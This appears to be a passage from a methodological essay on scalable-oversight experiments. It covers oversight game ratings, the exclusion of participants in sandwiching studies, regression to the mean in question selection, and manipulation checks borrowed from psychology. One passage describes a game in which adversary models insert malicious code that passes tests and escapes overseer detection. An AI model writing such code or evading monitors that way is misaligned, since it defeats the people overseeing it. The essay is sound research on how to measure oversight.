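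Engels and colleagues then compared the game ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. In their model, a system below some level of general ability can't play the game properly, so small improvements don't change its game rating. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line with slope α until it plays as well as the game allows, and then stays flat. If α is 0.5, two overseers on the sloped part of the curve who are 200 points apart on Chatbot Arena differ by only 100 points in the game. If both are on the same flat part, their game ratings don't differ at all.

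How much ratings rose with general ability varied greatly between games. In debates about TruthfulQA questions, judges improved while debaters stayed about the same. With malicious code, adversaries improved quickly and overseers hardly at all. The choice of questions also mattered, since ratings for both roles were mostly flat in debates about BoolQ questions. An experimenter who picked a BoolQ judge for its low leaderboard rank might have got one that was no worse at the task than a higher-ranked model.

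For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 9.4% to 13.5% in the other games. These estimates depend on the fitted curves and allow for a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model. The same leaderboard gap can therefore affect oversight very differently depending on the task.

Game ratings come much closer than leaderboards to measuring the ability an oversight experiment needs, but a rating can still combine several skills. In the code game, an adversary won only if its altered program passed the original tests, gave the wrong output on a chosen input and escaped detection. Stronger models produced working malicious code more often, but overseers were no more likely to miss that code than working malicious code from weaker models. To test whether overseers can detect hidden code,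 experimenters should therefore compare adversaries only on programs that work.

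## Removing judges or questions after a failed check

If unaided judges do too well, experimenters can drop the judges with the highest scores, drop the questions that most judges got right, or tighten the restriction and run the experiment again. Dropping data is quick and free, but it lowers the baseline even if the restriction is no more effective than before, because experimenters choose what to drop using the same scores that make up the baseline.

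### The two people Bowman and colleagues left out

On each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded the one participant of five who did far better than the others without help. On MMLU, that person scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants beat the model's best score.

Bowman and colleagues removed the two participants because sandwiching requires people who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

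Luck doesn't plausibly explain a score of 84%, because a person whose true accuracy is 57% will usually score within 10 points of that on 100 questions. If the person cheated, the score doesn't measure a restricted judge, and removing it corrects an error. But if the person is a trivia expert who followed the rules, the score is evidence that the restriction doesn't work on everyone. If two of the ten participants are such experts, the share of experts in the pool they came from could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

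The next table includes the two people who were removed. Its last row gives a range for the average gain, assuming that the assistant didn't lower their scores.

| | MMLU, four people | MMLU, all five | QuALITY, four people | QuALITY, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided average | 57.2% | 62.6% | 48.6% | 56.7% |
| Lead of the model's best score | 8.4 points | 3.0 points | 18.3 points | 10.2 points |
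| Lead of the plain model | 0 points | −5.4 points | 10.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Gain from the assistant | 18.2 points | 14.6 to 17.8 points | 28.2 points | 22.6 to 24.8 points |

On MMLU, the model's best score is only 3.0 points ahead of all five people, which is within sampling error, so the evidence that the model was stronger than the participants depends on the exclusion. On QuALITY, the model's best score is clearly ahead with or without the exclusion.

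The gain from the assistant shrinks on both tasks but remains large. Someone who already gets 84% right can gain at most 16 points, so including that person must lower an average gain of 18.2 points.

Bowman and colleagues list the removal among the limitations of their results and call it "a real but unavoidable selection effect". They could hardly guarantee that the participants met the requirements for sandwiching without it, but it made them less likely to see cases where the assistant didn't help at all, since people who do very well alone are the most likely to gain nothing.

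The effect was partly avoidable, because a short unaided test before the experiment could have identified such people. Instead, everyone answered the aided questions first, so the researchers already had both people's aided results when they saw the unaided scores. Nothing suggests that those results influenced the decision, but a rule written beforehand would have removed the doubt.

### Removing judges who were only lucky

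A cutoff closer to the average mostly removes judges who got lucky. Suppose every judge has a true accuracy of 60% and answers 20 two-option questions. About a quarter of them will get 14 or more right. If the experimenters drop that quarter, the remaining judges average 55%, but they would still average 60% on new questions. Comparing the 55% with their aided score on new questions would therefore overstate the gain by 5 points.

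Removal can distort the result more if different people answer with and without help, because only the unaided group's results show who does well alone. Suppose a quarter of the judges know the subject and score 90% in either condition, while a debate raises the others from 50% to 70%. The true gain is 15 points for the whole group and 20 points for the judges who don't know the subject. If the experimenters drop the knowledgeable judges from the unaided group alone, they compare 75% with 50% and report a gain of 25 points, which is too high for the whole group and for the judges who don't know the subject.

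### Questions that five people got wrong

An unusually low score on a question is partly bad luck, so the next group of judges will probably score higher on it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any set of questions that researchers chose because a few people failed them, including QuALITY's HARD subset.

A question counts as HARD if at most two of Pang and colleagues' five timed annotators got it right. Assume that every annotator has a 50% chance on every question, which is close to their actual average. Of the 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, one has nobody right, five have one person right and ten have two. Half of the questions would therefore get the HARD label, even though all of them are equally difficult. On those questions, the five annotators' average score would be

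(1 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 10 × 2) / (16 × 5) = 25/80 ≈ 31%

and new annotators would score 50%.

The questions in the real dataset do differ in difficulty. When new readers had unlimited time, their majority votes were right on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones. HARD questions make up 49.9% of the dataset, so their share alone doesn't show this difference.

If some questions really are harder, new judges will also do worse on the HARD ones, but not as badly as the judges who selected them. As before, *m* is the number of judges per question and ρ the correlation between their results. If the true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for proportions, then

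expected score of new judges = overall average + w × (score of selecting judges − overall average)

w = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to QuALITY's rule with an overall average of 50%.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of true success rates | Score of the five selecting judges on HARD questions | Expected score of new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 31% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 24% | 36% |
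| 0.6 | 39 points | 12% | 16% |

If an experimenter took the baseline from the selecting judges and gave new judges a worthless debate, accuracy would appear to rise by 12 points at a correlation of 0.2 and by 19 points at a correlation of zero. The baseline therefore has to come from judges who played no part in choosing the questions. Using 20 selecting judges instead of five would reduce the error but not remove it, since *w* would rise from 0.56 to 0.83 at a correlation of 0.2.

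A model judge may give the same answers every time, so little of its score would come from luck that a retest could reverse. The selection can still fit that model's particular weaknesses, as it did with Ovcharov's screened exam items.

Selection can also distort the expert ceiling. Pang and colleagues sensibly measured it with new annotators whose answers had not helped set the answer key. However, they had removed any untimed annotator whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round, which is reasonable when building a dataset but probably raised the ceiling. The gap between Bowman and colleagues' unaided QuALITY score and their borrowed ceiling may therefore be too wide, because Bowman's team removed strong participants from the unaided group and Pang's team removed weak ones from the expert group.

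### Tightening the restriction and trying again

The best response to a failed check is usually to tighten the restriction and collect new data, rather than discard some of the existing data. Experimenters might cut the reading time from five minutes to two, or hide the text altogether. They then have to repeat the aided condition too, because the old aided scores were collected under the old restriction. Too tight a limit can also make the help less useful. Judges with 30 seconds may not have time to check a debater's quotation against the text, so a poor result might be due to the time limit.

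Each new attempt gives the restriction another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the researchers accept a restriction if unaided judges get no more than 27 of 50 two-option questions right. Judges whose true accuracy is 60% will pass that test 23% of the time. If the researchers try three versions of the restriction and true accuracy stays at 60% under all of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. They can guard against this by treating all the attempts as pilots and, after choosing a version, measuring the baseline once more on new judges.

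### Random removal, inattention and speed

Some exclusions have nothing to do with a judge's accuracy. Carro and colleagues, for example, balanced their belief groups by removing responses at random from the larger one. Random removal doesn't bias accuracy within a group, but it changes the overall average by changing the mix of groups. Researchers can get the same average in expectation as they would by removing responses, with less noise, if they keep every response and give the two groups equal weight.

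The final groups were not always balanced. The consultancy experiment had 48 people with the true belief and 32 with the false one, while the main debate experiment had 47 and 45. When the two belief groups are weighted equally, accuracy falls from 49.0% to 46.4% in consultancy and rises from 40.9% to 57.3% in debate. These figures are close to the published ones, so the imbalance made little difference.

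Excluding people for careless work requires more caution. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, a loss of about 27%. After collecting the data, they excluded people who had finished quickly or failed an attention check, which asked about an uncontroversial aspect of the topic. The check came after the debate or consultancy, so the kind of help a person received could affect whether they passed.

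Removing judges who fail a check could make one useless method look better than another. In a hypothetical case, half the judges are careful and 70% accurate, half are careless and 50% accurate, and neither method changes anyone's answers. Everyone passes the check after a short consultancy, so accuracy is 60%. After a longer debate, half the careless judges fail it, and the remaining judges average 63%. Equal failure rates would not rule out this bias, because the check might remove slow readers under one method and bored readers under the other.

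A judge who finishes quickly may already know the answer or may be clicking at random, so speed alone is an ambiguous reason to exclude someone. On two-option questions, excluding judges who know the answer lowers the baseline, while excluding random clickers usually raises it. A minimum time based on the length of the text is easier to defend. Carro and colleagues' debates had up to 600 words, which take two minutes to read at 300 words per minute, so someone who spent 20 seconds on a debate of that length cannot have read it properly.

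### What psychologists argue about

Psychologists have a similar problem because they cannot assign states of mind directly. To study anxiety, they might show people a frightening film and then, as a manipulation check, ask how anxious they feel. Leon Festinger warned in one of the first articles on laboratory experiments that it is "rarely safe to assume" a manipulation will succeed, and Ejelöv and Luke used the phrase in the title of their 2020 evaluation of such checks. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* cites Ejelöv and Luke on the common concern about whether a treatment reached the people it was meant for.

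Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, found at least one manipulation check in 204 of 614 articles from five psychology journals. They also cite a survey in which more than three quarters of social psychologists thought a well-designed laboratory experiment needs one. *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* defends the checks as scientific quality control.

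Hauser and colleagues object that a check can change what it is supposed to measure. In one study they describe, making people sad lowered their reported life satisfaction, but not if the experimenters first asked about their feelings. In another, people answered reasoning problems more reflectively after passing a trick attention question. An attention question before a debate could likewise make judges read the debate more carefully.

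Moving the check to the end avoids this, but tired people may then fail it even if they paid attention earlier. Attention also varies a lot during a study. In a survey with four attention questions, the correlations between passing one and passing another were only 0.38 to 0.46. Kane and Barabas (2018), in *No Harm in Checking*, are more favourable to using factual questions to test whether online participants are paying attention.

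An older example from Hauser and colleagues' article resembles removing knowledgeable judges. Stanley Schachter studied whether anxiety makes people want company. In some of his experiments, the manipulation did not make people significantly more anxious. He then regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were, and a previously nonsignificant relationship became significant. But the new groups were not randomly assigned, so people who reported more anxiety might have differed in other ways.

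Judges who remain after high scorers are excluded may differ from those removed in more than knowledge. They may be less careful or less motivated, which would affect how they use a debate. According to *Making inferential leaps*, a manipulation should change only the intended construct. Selecting judges by their scores makes that harder to achieve.

The psychologists worry that people answering a verbal check may not know or admit what they feel, and 188 of the 204 articles with a check used a verbal one. This matters less in oversight experiments, because an unaided baseline measures performance directly, on the same scale as the final result. The disagreement about whether to exclude people who fail a check applies almost unchanged. *To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020) describes it in accounting research, where some authors recommend exclusion to increase statistical power and others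 warn that it endangers randomisation.

Hauser and colleagues prefer to check the manipulation in a pilot study. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* suggests using the results to improve the wording, the incentives or the choice of recruitment platform. In a restricted-judge experiment, a pilot can show that some judges read too fast or know too much, and researchers can then change the restriction or the recruitment before the main experiment.

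### Rules written in advance

An exclusion rule is safest if the researchers write it before the experiment and base it on information they collect before giving any help. For example, they could ask everyone 40 screening questions without help and exclude anyone who gets at least 30 right. This would remove about 95% of people whose true accuracy is 84%, but only 1.4% of those whose true accuracy is 57%. The researchers then have to measure the baseline on different questions, because the screening scores of the people who remain slightly underestimate their true accuracy.

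Screening still limits the results to supervisors who cannot do the task alone, which is the group sandwiching requires, rather than everyone who might be hired as a judge.

A rule for removing judges can be bad even if it is written in advance. "Remove anyone who beats the model without help" would have excluded the same two people from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. But it would also guarantee that the remaining judges score no higher than the model, so that part of the check could never fail. It could still fail under a rule based on reading speed, formal training, or a fixed cutoff on separate questions.

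Researchers who find a problem after the experiment may have good reasons to exclude someone, such as logged evidence that a judge pasted questions into a chatbot. They should report the unaided baseline, the aided score and the gain both with and without the excluded people, along with how many were excluded from each condition and why. From the published averages alone, a reader can recompute the unaided baseline for all five of Bowman and colleagues' MMLU participants, but can only put limits on their gain from the assistant.

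Analyzing every judge, including those who failed the check, gives what *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* calls an intention-to-treat estimate. It measures the effect of assigning people to a condition, whether or not the manipulation produced the intended state. In an oversight experiment, that is the average gain for everyone the researchers tried to restrict. The gain for judges who were truly restricted is often more interesting, but estimating it requires correctly identifying those judges without changing the comparison in other ways.

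If the results with and without the exclusion agree, the exclusion hardly matters. They can differ a lot, though. The model's lead on MMLU, for example, is 8.4 points with four people and 3.0 with all five. If the difference is that large, the ordering depends on who counts as a non-expert. A larger group of judges, screened before the experiment, could settle the ordering, but another exclusion rule can't.
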